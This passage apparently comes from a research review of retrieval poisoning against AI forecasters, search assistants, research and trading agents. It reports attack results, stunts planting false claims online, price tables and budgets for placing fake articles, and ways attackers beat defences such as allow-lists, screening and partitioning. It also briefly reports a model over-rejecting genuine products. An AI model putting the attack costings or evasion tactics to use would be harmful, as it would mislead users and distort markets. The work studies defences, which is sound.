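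Prior knowledge can protect a model asked about password managers, but it helps little with a product too new to be in the model's training data. Suspicion still protects the model in that case, but also makes it reject real things. The samples are small, and Claude made no wrong rejections on 11 clean questions about other software, so its excessive caution may be specific to OpenClaw.

SearchGEO also uses a measure closer to a probability. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how far it has moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's claim, and Chen and colleagues subtract the clean answer's score from the attacked answer's score. Successful attacks moved answers by 0.69 on average and failed ones by 0.01. But among failed attacks that used a chain of sources citing one another, 15% still moved the answer by at least 0.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a planted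 target, but its answers moved by at least 0.3 in 8 of 264 cases. Each comparison used one clean and one attacked run, so some of these movements may be ordinary variation between runs.

On finance questions, Claude's answers moved 0.11 away from the attacker's claim on average. A forecaster that moves away from the claims in suspicious articles in this way would have a negative shift. Planted content would still affect its forecasts, but a reversal rate alone wouldn't show that effect.

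### A trading agent and a stronger attacker

Liu and colleagues built AutoRedTrader to test trading agents. It makes small changes to real financial news and adds the altered items to the agent's news archive every day. The agent also sees price data and keeps a memory of earlier news and decisions. Over 60 days of Bitcoin trading in 2023, planted items made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, but its choice to buy, sell or hold differed from its choice in a run without planted items on only 16 days (27%).

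The agent's reading included so many planted items that it probably saw at least one nearly every day. The 27% is therefore closer to a result from forced context than from the agent's own retrieval. It is well below the 60% of stock decisions that a fabricated article changed in Zhang and Stadie's basic forecaster. Small edits to ordinary news are weaker evidence than an invented event, and the trading agent also had prices to weigh against them.

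An agent choosing among three actions can make the same choice even after its forecast shifts a lot, just as a forecast can shift a lot without crossing a threshold at 0.5. An agent that buys whenever it puts the chance of a price rise above 60% will still buy if planted news lowers its estimate from 90% to 65%.

AutoRedTrader can do two things that a publisher cannot. It learns from the agent's responses, recording how often each type of change has altered a decision and choosing the more successful types more often. The probability of choosing type *s* is

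P(*s*) = (1 + *α* × *h*ₛ) / sum of (1 + *α* × *h*) over all types

where *h*ₛ is the number of times that type has worked and *α* sets how strongly past success counts. It can also write to the agent's own prompt, where it adds instructions that encourage biases such as overconfidence or an exaggerated fear of losses. A publisher sees no decisions and has no access to the prompt.

The number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 13 without the feedback, and to 14 without the added biases. Liu and colleagues didn't remove both together, so the result for a true publisher, who would have neither advantage, is unknown, but most of the effect remained when either one was removed. Differences of two or three days could easily be due to chance. If the days are treated as independent, the 95% interval for 16 out of 60 is 17% to 39%. The agent's memory links the days, so the real uncertainty is probably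 larger.

Liu and colleagues don't report how often the agent's decisions change on a clean rerun. If that rate were as high as the 17% in Zhang and Stadie's stock tests, the attack itself would account for only about ten of the 27 percentage points. Profit can't be used as a substitute because it didn't track how many decisions changed. The clean agent gained 23.5% over the period and the attacked one 22.3%, while three other attacks changed fewer decisions and raised the gain to between 40% and 53%.

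### Feeds that contain only one side

*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) tested whether a ranking system can steer an agent by selecting which ordinary opinions it sees, without inventing any events. The agents read posts about remote work and then chose between an office-based, a hybrid and a remote-first policy. One small model, Llama 3.2-3B, always chose remote-first after a balanced feed. It switched to hybrid in 34 of 50 runs when 40 of its 50 posts favoured the office and the rest were neutral. Reordering the posts in the balanced feed had no significant effect.

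Another model, Gemma 4, chose hybrid in all 300 runs. The planted content may have had no effect, or it may have shifted the model toward another option without changing its choice. Asking the model for a probability would distinguish between these possibilities.

Usman also looked for a short test to predict which models are easy to steer. He gave each model five documents favouring one side, then five favouring the other, and measured the difference in its decisions. In three open-weight model families he had held back to check the test, with six decisions each, that difference closely tracked the effect of 45 different documents (rank correlation 0.86). The short test raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 13 cases where the larger set had a substantial effect.

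A similar screen could save money in tests of forecasters, but it would need its own validation. The five-document results did not significantly predict the effect of 45 documents presented all at once as search results, a format closer to how a forecaster reads. A warning that the selection might be biased didn't reliably help.

OpenAI's newer models were harder to steer. Usman tested three versions of GPT-5.6 in Codex, the company's coding agent. The 45 one-sided documents had no statistically significant effect in any of the 18 combinations of model and decision. Each combination had only 20 pairs of runs, so he could have missed moderate effects.

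### Refusing a product and revising a forecast

SearchGEO's results for its near-immune models seem hard to reconcile with the forecasting results. When Zhang and Stadie gave an invented report to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, newer models from the same two companies, it reversed most opposing forecasts. None of these studies gave one model both tasks, so differences between model versions may explain some of the gap, though differences between the tasks probably explain more.

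An adviser can leave out an unfamiliar product at little cost because familiar ones will usually do. A forecaster searches precisely because it needs news that it doesn't already know. It also has to give a number, and even a doubtful report should affect that number. Suppose the forecast would be 0.95 if a report were true and 0.15 if it were false. A forecaster that gives the report a probability *q* of being true should answer

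*p* = 0.95*q* + 0.15(1 − *q*)

which passes 0.5 once *q* exceeds about 0.44. An adviser might reasonably want to be 90% sure before recommending a food supplement. The same degree of doubt can therefore produce a refusal in one task and a reversal in the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Stadie's forecasters rarely expressed any doubt about the invented event.

A forecaster that discarded every passage Claude Sonnet 5 flagged as fabricated in Zhang and Stadie's test would lose more than two-thirds of the genuine reporting.

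Even with the option to refuse, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended half of FORGE's invented brands. What the model already knows also matters. FORGE's success rate averaged 23% for phones and computers and 82% for restaurants, and it was generally lower in categories where models named the same real brands without any web pages to read (a correlation of −0.65). A forecaster can use base rates, but it has no stored knowledge of whether a regulator fined a company yesterday. That may be why GPT-5.6 held its position against 45 opinions about remote work but followed a single report of an event.

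## What planting costs on the live web

In the archive experiments, planting an article meant adding a text to a database, which was free and never failed. On the live web, someone has to pay for a page, a crawler has to find it, and the page has to stay up until a forecaster searches. A few people have tried this in public with trivial claims, and two older frauds show how markets reacted to false news about real companies.

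### A card-game title, a hot-dog contest and a restaurant

Stoner, who writes about computer security on his own website, declared himself world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a real card game that has no world championship as far as he knows. He registered a domain for about $12, posted a press release written by a language model, and added a paragraph citing it to the game's Wikipedia article. The work took about twenty minutes. Several chatbots with web search then named him as champion, though he gives no figure for how quickly. The Wikipedia paragraph stayed up from early 2025 until he published his account in 2026, then disappeared within minutes. The paragraph and the press release looked like two agreeing sources, the arrangement that most often misled Gemini 3 Flash in Chen and colleagues' tests.

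Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that, in a similar test, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes on a page for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating the ranking as fact, though Claude reportedly was not fooled, according to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026).

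Both men chose subjects with almost no coverage on the web. Stoner guessed that his query had about ten meaningful sources, and Gizmodo noted that search interest in Germain's topic was flat. Articles planted for forecasting questions usually compete with more real news, as they did on Zhang and Stadie's price-level questions.

The hot-dog page is still useful evidence about speed. But one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, and news outlets seldom report failed attempts.

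An attacker may not need a new page if anyone can write on a page that already ranks well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this at Cornell Tech with 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. They used three open-source research agents, which search repeatedly and write a report with citations. For each topic, they picked the user-written page that the agent's searches returned most often, usually a Reddit thread. They left the live page unchanged, but intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to that page's summary.

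| Agent | Altered page reached the agent | Report named the invented product | The same, when the page reached the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

Across all reports, the range was 22–37%. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as a share of all reports, but those are the rates in the last column.

Even those rates apply only if the search engine chooses the attacker's 13 words for a summary of about 25 words. When Zhang and colleagues instead added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, on three pages per topic, 18–31% of reports named the product. Results also varied by subject. On cryptocurrency investments, the topic closest to financial forecasting, the agents named the invented coin in 0–30% of the runs that exposed them to it. In a later test on 460 questions about medical supplements, 10%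 of reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

These figures leave out the delay before a search engine picks up a new comment and the chance that a moderator deletes it first. Moderators catch some attempts. One told 404 Media, for *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, about deleting a thread in which an app's makers had apparently posed as an ordinary user asking about cholesterol. Nobody has published the share of planted posts that stay up long enough to affect a forecast.

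### Two frauds that moved prices

The fake Walmart–Litecoin press release described earlier went out on 13 September 2021. Crawley (2021) reported that Litecoin rose from $175.45 to $225.75 and then fell back to $178. Fox Business' *Litecoin tumbles on fake Walmart press release* (2021) gives a higher peak of $233.44, a 33% rise from the same starting price. According to *Litecoin Surges, Then Plunges After Fake News*, the price gave up its gains within an hour, and dozens of media outlets repeated the story. Whoever wrote the release needed to publish it only once, because these outlets and the Litecoin Foundation's own Twitter account spread it for free.

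On 14 May 2015, someone filed an offer for Avon, the cosmetics firm, on the US regulator's public database in the name of a company that did not exist. The offer was $18.75 a share, nearly three times Avon's price. Avon's shares rose from $6.60 to $8.00 in about half an hour, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them three times. Then Bloomberg reported that Avon had called the offer fake. These details come from *Bulgarian Man Arrested And Charged In Manhattan Federal Court*, in which the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes the allegations in an indictment.

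The same indictment describes an earlier false offer, for a chocolate company in 2012, that had much less effect. It appeared after the market had closed, and before trading resumed the company announced that the offer looked fake. The shares rose about 4.6% during the next day's trading, and no shares were sold from the accused trader's accounts.

False news about a prominent company may therefore affect a market for only minutes. It could affect an AI forecaster for longer, because the page may stay online after the price has recovered. A forecaster that searches later can also find the denial, but false news about an obscure subject may never be denied.

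The SEC (2015), the US securities regulator, put the alleged profit on Avon at only about $5,000, and Fortune (2015) noted that the trader had still lost about $85,000 on the whole position. Three weeks after the filing, a court froze two brokerage accounts holding about $2 million. Police in Bulgaria arrested the trader in March 2016 on charges that included six counts of fraud or insider trading, each carrying a maximum sentence of 20 years.

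### Prices for each part of the job

Most published prices for placing an article date from 2019. *The Price of Influence* describes how the security company Recorded Future invented a company that year and hired one disinformation seller to praise it and another to attack it. The two campaigns cost $1,850 and $4,200, according to Euronews (2019).

| What the money buys | Published price | Year |
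|---|---|---|
| An article by a human writer, up to 1,000 characters | $15 | 2019 |
| A new web domain | about $12 | 2025 |
| Phone verification for one fake account | 8 to 50 cents | 2025 |
| 10,000 likes or 200 comments on social media | €10 | 2022–23 |
| A planted article on a minor website | $180 | 2019 |
| A planted article on a regional news site | $600 | 2019 |
| A planted article on a prominent design site | $8,405 | 2019 |
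| A planted article in a major financial newspaper | $49,440 | 2019 |

The lower placement prices come from a rate card that Fortune (2019) reviewed, and the two highest come from a price list described in Axios' *Disinformation as a service crosses borders with ease* (2019). These are asking prices. Fortune counted four articles that the sellers placed, one of them in a newspaper nearly a century old, and Axios counted two. Neither reported a placement at the top of the list, so the sellers may not be able to deliver what they offer for $49,440.

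**Writing** an article now costs almost nothing. A language model can write 500 words for roughly a cent, compared with about $45 at the $15 rate SensorsTechForum reported. Checking the article takes longer than writing it. Zhang and Stadie rejected 40 of 230 articles for their prediction-market questions even after two rounds of redrafting, and one of them read every article they approved.

**A place to publish** can be a new domain, someone else's news site or an account on a platform. Accounts are cheap. *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (Min, 2025) reports a lowest verification price of 8 cents, and the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which tracks this market, puts the typical verification price at around 50 cents.

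**Prominence** is harder to price. The index also lists the €10 bundles of likes and comments, but those raise a post's standing on a social platform, and none of the forecasting experiments tested whether they help a page in a news search. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that legitimate businesses spend more than $80 billion a year on conventional search optimisation, which suggests that a high rank on a contested subject is expensive. Occasionally a page can get one for free by attracting links. *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* is by a blogger who, like several other people, fell for an AI-written story about a media company that replaced its reporters with AI. Stories like that can earn links from the people who care most about false news.

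**Indexing** has no published success rate. The effect of an indexing delay depends on the question. A one-day delay would defeat an attack on a forecast due the same evening, but would make little difference to an attack on Lu and Zhang's forecasters, which searched the previous 60 days.

**The risk of getting caught** can outweigh everything else. In the Avon case, the frozen accounts held about 400 times the alleged profit. If a trader would lose all of that money on conviction, a 0.25% chance of losing it would cancel out an expected gain of $5,000, before counting prison. This only illustrates the scale, because frozen money is not necessarily forfeited. An attacker who can't be traced faces much less risk. On the day of the Litecoin release, it was still unclear who had published it, according to SlashGear's *Fake Walmart Litecoin Partnership Claim Briefly Pumps LTC* (2021).

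### A budget with low and high assumptions

The two budgets below use the earlier cost formula, which divides the price by the product of the chance of indexing and the extra reversals. The prices are published and the reversal rates are measured, but the indexing chances are guesses.

In the low-budget scenario, a language model writes the article for a cent, the attacker puts it on a $12 domain, and crawlers index 90% of such articles in time. The target is Zhang and Stadie's copy of the AIA Forecaster, answering political questions. With one article in the archive, the reversal rate was 63%, 58 points above the 5% floor measured on their single-search system.

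$12.01 / (0.9 × 0.58) ≈ $23 per extra reversal

In the high budget, a person writes the article for $45, a regional news site publishes it for $600, and crawlers index 20% of such articles in time. The target is the single hybrid search on stock questions, where one article caused about 8.4 extra reversals per 100 opposing forecasts.

$645 / (0.2 × 0.084) ≈ $38,400 per extra reversal

The same prices also give the cost of shifting Lu and Zhang's basic forecaster by 20 points, which took about four indexed articles, or perhaps seven after subtracting the effect of placebo articles. The table assumes each article is on its own site. It starts from the low budget and changes one assumption at a time.

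| Assumptions | Cost per extra reversal | Cost of a 20-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| All low | $23 | $53 |
| Human writer | $109 | $253 |
| Regional news site | $1,150 | $2,670 |
| 20% indexed in time | $104 | $240 |
| Harder target (right-hand column: seven articles) | $159 | $93 |
| All high | $38,400 | $22,600 |

The cost depends most on where the content is published. Moving from a new domain to a regional news site multiplies the cost by 50, while each of the other changes multiplies it by about 2 to 7.

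The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because crawlers are likely to visit an established news site often, so part of the $600 pays for a better chance of indexing. If that chance were 95%, each indexed article on the news site would cost about $630, and the $12 domain would still be cheaper as long as crawlers picked up more than about 2% of its articles in time. Whether the expensive option is ever necessary therefore depends on how often search indices pick up articles from new, unknown sites, and nobody has published that rate.

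The table doesn't account for one article reaching every forecaster that searches for its subject, which can lower the cost per reversal when several systems answer the same question. Zhang and colleagues found 37 user-written pages that appeared repeatedly in the searches of both STORM and Co-STORM. The table also omits legal risk, which raises the cost. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2 million adds an expected $2,000 to each attempt, nearly 90 times the low budget for one reversal.

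The $23 figure also doesn't measure the cost of misleading a commercial product, which searches the whole web instead of a few thousand passages.

### What a test costs

An attacker pays for each article and a tester pays for each forecast, so one cost can't be estimated from the other. Zhang and Stadie's stock experiments took about 113,000 calls to their forecasting systems and cost $1,150, including $700 for the two multi-agent designs. Their 308 prediction-market questions cost about another $600. One forecast from the AIA copy cost $0.26, nearly 90 times the $0.003 for a single-search system.

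A test with 200 questions, each run eight times clean and eight times attacked, needs 3,200 forecasts. At those rates, it would cost about $10 for a single-search system and $832 for the AIA copy. Adding attacked runs with two, four and eight articles to draw a cost curve would bring the totals to $24 and $2,080. At the $8 that FutureSearch charged for the forecast described earlier, the basic test would cost $25,600.

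Small open models are even cheaper to test if the tester has the hardware. Lu and Zhang's whole study used roughly 90 hours on one graphics processor. These figures exclude the time people spent writing briefs and checking articles.

### Why researchers have not planted false news

Testing a forecaster on the live web would require publishing a false claim about a real event whose outcome is still open, and people would read it too. A false report that a company had been fined could move its share price, even if the tester didn't intend that. Zhang and colleagues thought it unethical to publish poisoned content even about restaurants and antivirus software, because it would pollute the information that everyone else relies on.

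The tester also could not retract the planted content, because deleting a page leaves its copies in place. Dozens of outlets had repeated the Litecoin story before the correction spread. Stoner points out that language models train on Wikipedia, so a false paragraph can persist in any model trained on a copy made before its removal.

Experiments with invented subjects avoid most of this harm. They also put a real page through real crawlers and into commercial products, which no archive experiment does. But an invented subject has no genuine coverage to compete with the planted page and no base rate to anchor a forecast, so these experiments make planting look easier than it would be on a real question. They can still do some harm. Stoner left a falsehood in an encyclopedia for about a year, and Recorded Future paid disinformation sellers whose articles were still online when Fortune wrote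 about them.

Researchers can plant false claims about real companies in a private archive because nobody outside the laboratory sees them. But the archive leaves out crawling, moderation, public denials and most of the competing pages. Zhang and colleagues' method, which alters live search results in transit, restores the competing pages and the search engine's own ranking. It still cannot show whether a new comment would stay up, or how soon the search engine would index it.

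Interception also fails on closed products because their searches run on the company's servers, so Zhang and colleagues could only count citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's. The same Reddit comment might therefore have very different chances of influencing the two, though a system may read pages it doesn't cite.

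Testers could fill part of the gap by publishing accurate articles on a new website, each relevant to an open forecasting question, and recording whether and when forecasters' searches return them. This would measure indexing, delay and exposure in competition with real web pages, without deceiving anyone. Forced-context tests could measure the reversal rate. The combined estimate would still leave out the effects of denials, deletions and any extra attention that a sensational falsehood attracts.

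## How defences change the number of articles needed

A defence can increase the number of planted articles needed to produce the same shift in a forecast, or make some shifts impossible. It can also leave the number unchanged but make each article more expensive. Both forecasting studies tested defences against the original attack, then against a version adapted to the defence. The second test matters more, because an attacker who learns of a defence will adapt to it.

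### Allow-lists and filters for machine-written text

Lu and Zhang tested three defences on their basic Qwen forecaster. The first was an allow-list that kept only the 2,000 most frequent of the archive's roughly 10,600 publishers. The second was a machine-text filter that removed articles whose wording a language model scored as too predictable, with the cutoff set to remove 5% of genuine news. The third made a separate forecast from each document and reported the median.

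| Defence | Planted articles (towards YES) | Shift | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Five | 0.215 | 74% |
| Allow-list | Five, from unlisted publishers | −0.004 | 14% |
| Allow-list | Five, under listed publishers' names | 0.213 | 77% |
| Machine-text filter | Five, as first written | about 0 | all articles removed |
| Machine-text filter | Five, generated with other settings | 0.174 | 67% |
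| One forecast per document | One | 0.028 | 18% |
| One forecast per document | Five | 0.132 | 52% |

The allow-list completely stopped articles from unlisted publishers, judged against the baseline of about 12–13% of forecasts that reversed with nothing planted. It failed when the articles carried a listed publisher's name, because the archive stored the name without verifying it. Lu and Zhang conclude that an allow-list needs proof of origin, such as signed feeds or verified domains.

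With that proof, an allow-list would mainly raise the price of each article. Instead of using a $12 domain, the attacker would have to place the article on an approved site, and placement on a regional news site cost $600 on the 2019 rate card. But Zhang and Stadie point out that a list including paid press-release wires would still admit their attacker.

The allow-list did not appear to reduce accuracy: the clean Brier score was 0.248 with it and 0.250 without it. However, this forecaster is a poor test of that effect because it scored better with no news at all. A forecaster that uses news well could lose more accuracy when the allow-list removes 8,600 smaller publishers.

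The machine-text filter removed every planted article as first written, and 92% when a different model measured predictability. With the other settings, it caught only 31%. Articles from a model that writes better may pass without changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Zhang and Stadie's articles for prediction-market questions, and a different machine-text detector placed 226 of the 230 drafts within the range of genuine news, although nobody had selected them for that. The filter's perfect result therefore reflects the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote Lu and Zhang's articles more than it reflects planted articles in general.

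### What the median can and cannot absorb

Taking the median of several forecasts limits how much a few corrupted ones can shift the result. With eight forecasts in order of size, the median is the midpoint of the fourth and fifth. Suppose eight runs without planted articles give 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20. Suppose also that planted articles push some of these forecasts to 0.95, starting with the lowest, which is the worst case.

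| Corrupted runs | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

With three corrupted runs, the two middle values (the fourth and fifth) are both honest, so the median stays within the range of the honest forecasts. With four, one of the middle values is corrupted and moves the median halfway towards the attacker's figure. With five, both are corrupted, and the attacker controls the result. The median is much safer than the mean with up to three corrupted runs but more dangerous with five.

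Statisticians call this limit the breakdown point, the largest share of the data that someone can replace without being able to push the result arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to work by Hampel in 1968 and the version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives the breakdown point of the median of *n* values as

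⌊(*n* − 1) / 2⌋ / *n*

where the brackets mean rounding down. For eight runs, this is 3/8. The mean has a breakdown point of zero because one extreme value can move it any distance. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so one run can move the mean of eight probabilities by at most 0.125, but a forecast of a share's return has no such limit.

Staying within the honest range does not rule out a reversal. If five honest runs predict a small rise and three a small fall, corrupting one or two of the five can turn the median negative. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, give a formula that accounts for this. They studied poisoned training data, but the formula applies to any median of an odd number *T* of values:

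*R* = *s* − (*T* + 1) / 2

Here *s* is the number of values on the safe side of a threshold, and *R* is the largest number of values an attacker can replace without being able to move the median across it. If seven of nine runs are below 0.5, *R* is 2. If only five are, *R* is 0, and one corrupted run could be enough to move the median across the threshold. A forecast is therefore easier to reverse when the honest runs disagree, however many runs the system makes.

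Five planted articles moved Lu and Zhang's defended forecaster by 0.132, about as far as one article moved the undefended one (0.13), so the defence made the attacker publish five times as many articles for a shift of that size. Five articles, the most Lu and Zhang tried, did not shift the defended forecast by 20 points. The defended forecaster made about seven forecasts per question, so four corrupted forecasts were enough to control the median, and about four of the five planted articles got past the relevance filter.

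Part of this improvement may come from removing the forecaster's tendency to raise its probability whenever it is given more articles. The same change improved its clean Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. Lu and Zhang did not test placebo articles on the defended version. If placebos had no effect on it, five planted articles produced a net shift of 0.132 instead of 0.179, about a quarter less.

Other ways of combining forecasts might work better than the median. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) shows that, in its setting, a truncated mean minimises the worst-case absolute error when some experts lie. A truncated mean discards extreme reports and averages the rest. The paper studies experts who report decisions and leaves probability forecasts to future work.

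### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that a given number of planted articles is too few for an attack to succeed, whatever the articles contain. Attack experiments can't establish this, because they can only show that a given number is enough. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first method with such a certificate for systems that write free text from retrieved passages. RobustRAG has the model answer separately from small groups of passages, usually one passage each, and then combines the answers.

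For multiple-choice questions, for example, the proof counts each passage as one vote. If the leading answer's margin among the honest passages is larger than the number of planted passages, the planted passages cannot change the winner. For free text, the method counts keywords across the answers or adds up the model's probabilities for each next word, which again limits the influence of any one passage.

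Xiang and colleagues' defence guaranteed a correct answer on 71% of 100 multiple-choice questions when one of ten passages was corrupted, compared with 81% correct when nothing was planted. On questions needing a short written answer, the guaranteed share was 38%, compared with 71% correct without an attack. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence, but the guaranteed share falls to zero when five of the ten passages are corrupted.

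The proof assumes that useful honest passages outnumber planted ones, and it doesn't cover the search that selects them. News pipelines can easily violate this assumption, since most of what Lu and Zhang's forecasters kept in the five-article test was planted. A forecasting certificate would also have to be weaker, because nobody knows the right answer when the forecast is made. It could guarantee only that the forecast stays on one side of a threshold, as in Hammoudeh and Lowd's formula.

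Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use contradictions between sources to exclude planted documents. The model answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then answers from the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, favouring higher-ranked documents in a tie. They prove that the chance of a planted document entering the group shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, if at most a fifth are planted and the contradiction checker makes few errors. With a perfect checker, the method works as long as fewer than half are planted.

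In one test, GPT-4o-mini received ten documents, and the top-ranked one contained a hidden command. Accuracy fell from 77% to 49% without a defence, and from 76% to 70% with this one. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false factual claims.

Two of the method's assumptions hold less well in forecasting. The first is that planted documents contradict honest ones. An invented fine need not contradict a genuine report on earnings, and forecasts of 0.15 and 0.60 differ without either being false, so a forecasting version would need its own rule for what counts as a contradiction. The second is that high search ranks are harder to corrupt. In Lu and Zhang's archive, the best-placed planted article had an average rank of 3.4, so breaking ties by rank could favour the attacker.

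Newer defences still address attacks in which planted texts are a small minority of those retrieved. By default, *PRA-RAG* (2026) corrupts 20% of eight retrieved texts, rounded down to one. Results under that setting cannot show what happens when an attacker publishes enough to fill most of the list.

### Screening passages and splitting the archive

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences with three of the newer commercial models in their study. In passage screening, the forecasting model first reads each of the five retrieved passages alone and removes any it considers fabricated. In partitioned retrieval, their version of RobustRAG, a fixed rule assigns every passage in the archive to one of eight parts. Each of eight runs searches only its own part, and the system reports the median of the eight forecasts.

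| Defence and test | Reversal, undefended | Reversal, defended |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, main stock questions | 74% | 23% |
| Screening, ForecastBench stock questions | 67% | 17% |
| Partitioning, main stock questions | 82% | 14% |
| Partitioning, ForecastBench stock questions | 22% | 14% |

The defended rates are close to what chance produces. A plain rerun reversed about 17% of opposing forecasts in a single-search system and 9% in the undefended median of eight. Screening also removed the measurable harm to users who followed the forecast. Without it, the planted article lowered the share of correct forecasts by 25 points on ForecastBench questions where the attacker's direction proved wrong.

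The fall from 82% to 14% favours partitioning because Zhang and Stadie gave the article to all eight undefended runs but only one of the defended runs. The fall from 22% to 14% is a more realistic comparison because both systems did their own searching, although the undefended one searched only once and the 95% intervals overlap.

Each defence failed against a different change. Four articles that covered the invented event from different angles raised the partitioned system's reversal rate from 15% to 38%, slightly above the 33% for eight runs that shared one archive. One reason may be that splitting the archive removes seven eighths of the competition a planted passage faces. This can be checked with copies of an altered article. If *k* copies fall into the eight parts at random, the expected share of parts that hold at least one is

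1 − (7/8)*ᵏ*

which gives 12.5%, 41%, 66% and 88% for one, four, eight and sixteen copies. The share of runs that retrieved a copy was 9%, 30%, 46% and 67%. A run therefore found a copy about three quarters of the time when its part held one, whereas a single search of the whole archive found the altered article only 26% of the time. Partitioning limits how many runs read a planted passage, but makes it more likely that at least one does.

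The limit also applies to passages, not articles. One invented article reached 14% of runs, more than the 12.5% possible if it stayed in one part. This probably happened because the archive divides articles into 220-word passages, so a longer article can end up in several parts. Assigning whole articles or whole publishers to a part would prevent this.

Screening, by contrast, still worked fairly well against several invented articles. With three in the context, 31% of opposing forecasts reversed, compared with 76% without screening. But while screening removed 99.7% of invented articles, it removed only 35% of genuine articles in which one fact had been changed. Those altered articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without screening.

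Screening therefore makes the attack much less effective but does not increase the number of articles needed, because one altered article is still enough to have the full, reduced effect. In these tests, the attacker's best single article caused about 58 extra reversals per 100 opposing forecasts without screening and about 15 with it, measured against a rerun rate of 17%.

### Both defences together

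Zhang and Stadie then had each of the eight runs screen its own passages before forecasting.

| Planted in the archive | Reversal, partitioning alone | Reversal, both defences | Runs that read a planted text, both defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invented article | 15% | 11% | under 1% |
| Four invented, different angles | 38% | 11% | under 1% |
| One altered genuine article | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| Four altered | 17% | 7% | 15% |
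| Eight altered | 19% | 14% | 23% |
| Sixteen altered | 26% | 18% | 38% |

With four planted articles, the combined defences protect against both kinds of attack, keeping reversal rates near the 9% floor. Screening removes the invented articles, and the altered ones are read in too few runs to determine the median. The protection is weaker with sixteen articles.

Before running the larger tests, Zhang and Stadie decided that the combination would count as beaten if the reversal rate rose at least 10 points above its four-article level and the 95% interval for the rise excluded zero. The rise was 7 points at eight articles and 11 points at sixteen, with an interval of 2 to 20. By this rule, beating the combination takes between nine and sixteen articles.

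The evidence that sixteen articles do better than chance is weaker. The test had only 42 questions, and the interval for the difference between 18% and the 9% floor is −3 to 20 points. A broader measure shows an effect. The attack changed 17% of decisions, compared with 9% in a rerun with nothing planted, and the interval for that difference is 1 to 15 points.

The 18% is about what the earlier exposure formula predicts. With sixteen articles, a planted text got past screening in a majority of the eight runs on 38% of questions. If those forecasts reverse at the 32% rate measured for altered articles and the rest at the 9% floor, the overall rate is

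0.38 × 0.32 + 0.62 × 0.09 ≈ 0.18

Such close agreement is partly luck, because there are so few questions. But it suggests that the reversal rate stays low partly because an altered article is weak evidence, which would still be true if the forecaster read one in every run.

Even sixteen articles may cost little. Putting each on its own $12 domain would cost $192, or more if some aren't indexed. The attacker would also have to find a genuine article to alter for each question.

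### The price on days without an attack

Defences run on every question, and most questions will probably have no planted articles. Zhang and Stadie therefore counted how many decisions each defence changed when no articles were planted, and compared this with the number that change when the undefended system runs again.

| Defence | Clean decisions changed | Changed by a rerun | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
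| Screening | 27% | 18% | 9 points |
| Partitioning | 21% | 9% | 12 points |
| Both | 29% | 9% | 20 points |

The figures for both defences come from a different set of 80 questions, on which partitioning alone changed 25% of decisions. Many of the changes were to making no call. With both defences on, the forecaster made no call 76% of the time, up from 62%. With screening alone, only 37% of confident calls stayed confident and in the same direction.

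Accuracy did not fall measurably, but the test could have missed a loss of a few points. The loss of information is clearer, since the combined system discarded 39% of the genuine passages its searches returned, and screening alone discarded 47% of the fresh genuine articles that Zhang and Stadie inserted as controls. Partitioning discards nothing, but it reduced the response to those articles by about a third. News that only one outlet has reported reaches only one or two runs, so it does not shift the median, whether it is true or false.

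Whether this price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Screening prevented about 51 reversals per 100 opposing forecasts when an invented article was present, and caused about 9 extra changes per 100 decisions when none was. If a needless change did as much harm as a reversal, screening would pay off only when planted articles reached the forecaster on more than about 15% of questions:

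0.15 × 51 ≈ 0.85 × 9

If a reversal did ten times as much harm as a withheld forecast, the threshold would be just under 2%. A withheld forecast usually does less damage than a confident wrong one, so this lower figure is probably closer for most users. When the attacker altered genuine articles, screening prevented no reversals, so it had no benefit to offset the harm of withheld forecasts.

Computing cost is a smaller obstacle. The combination makes 48 model calls per forecast, 40 to screen passages and eight to forecast, while the basic system makes one. At the basic system's $0.003 per forecast, 48 calls would cost about $0.14, and the total should be lower because each screening call covers only one passage. The copy of the AIA Forecaster cost $0.26 per forecast with no defence.

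### Systems that search the open web

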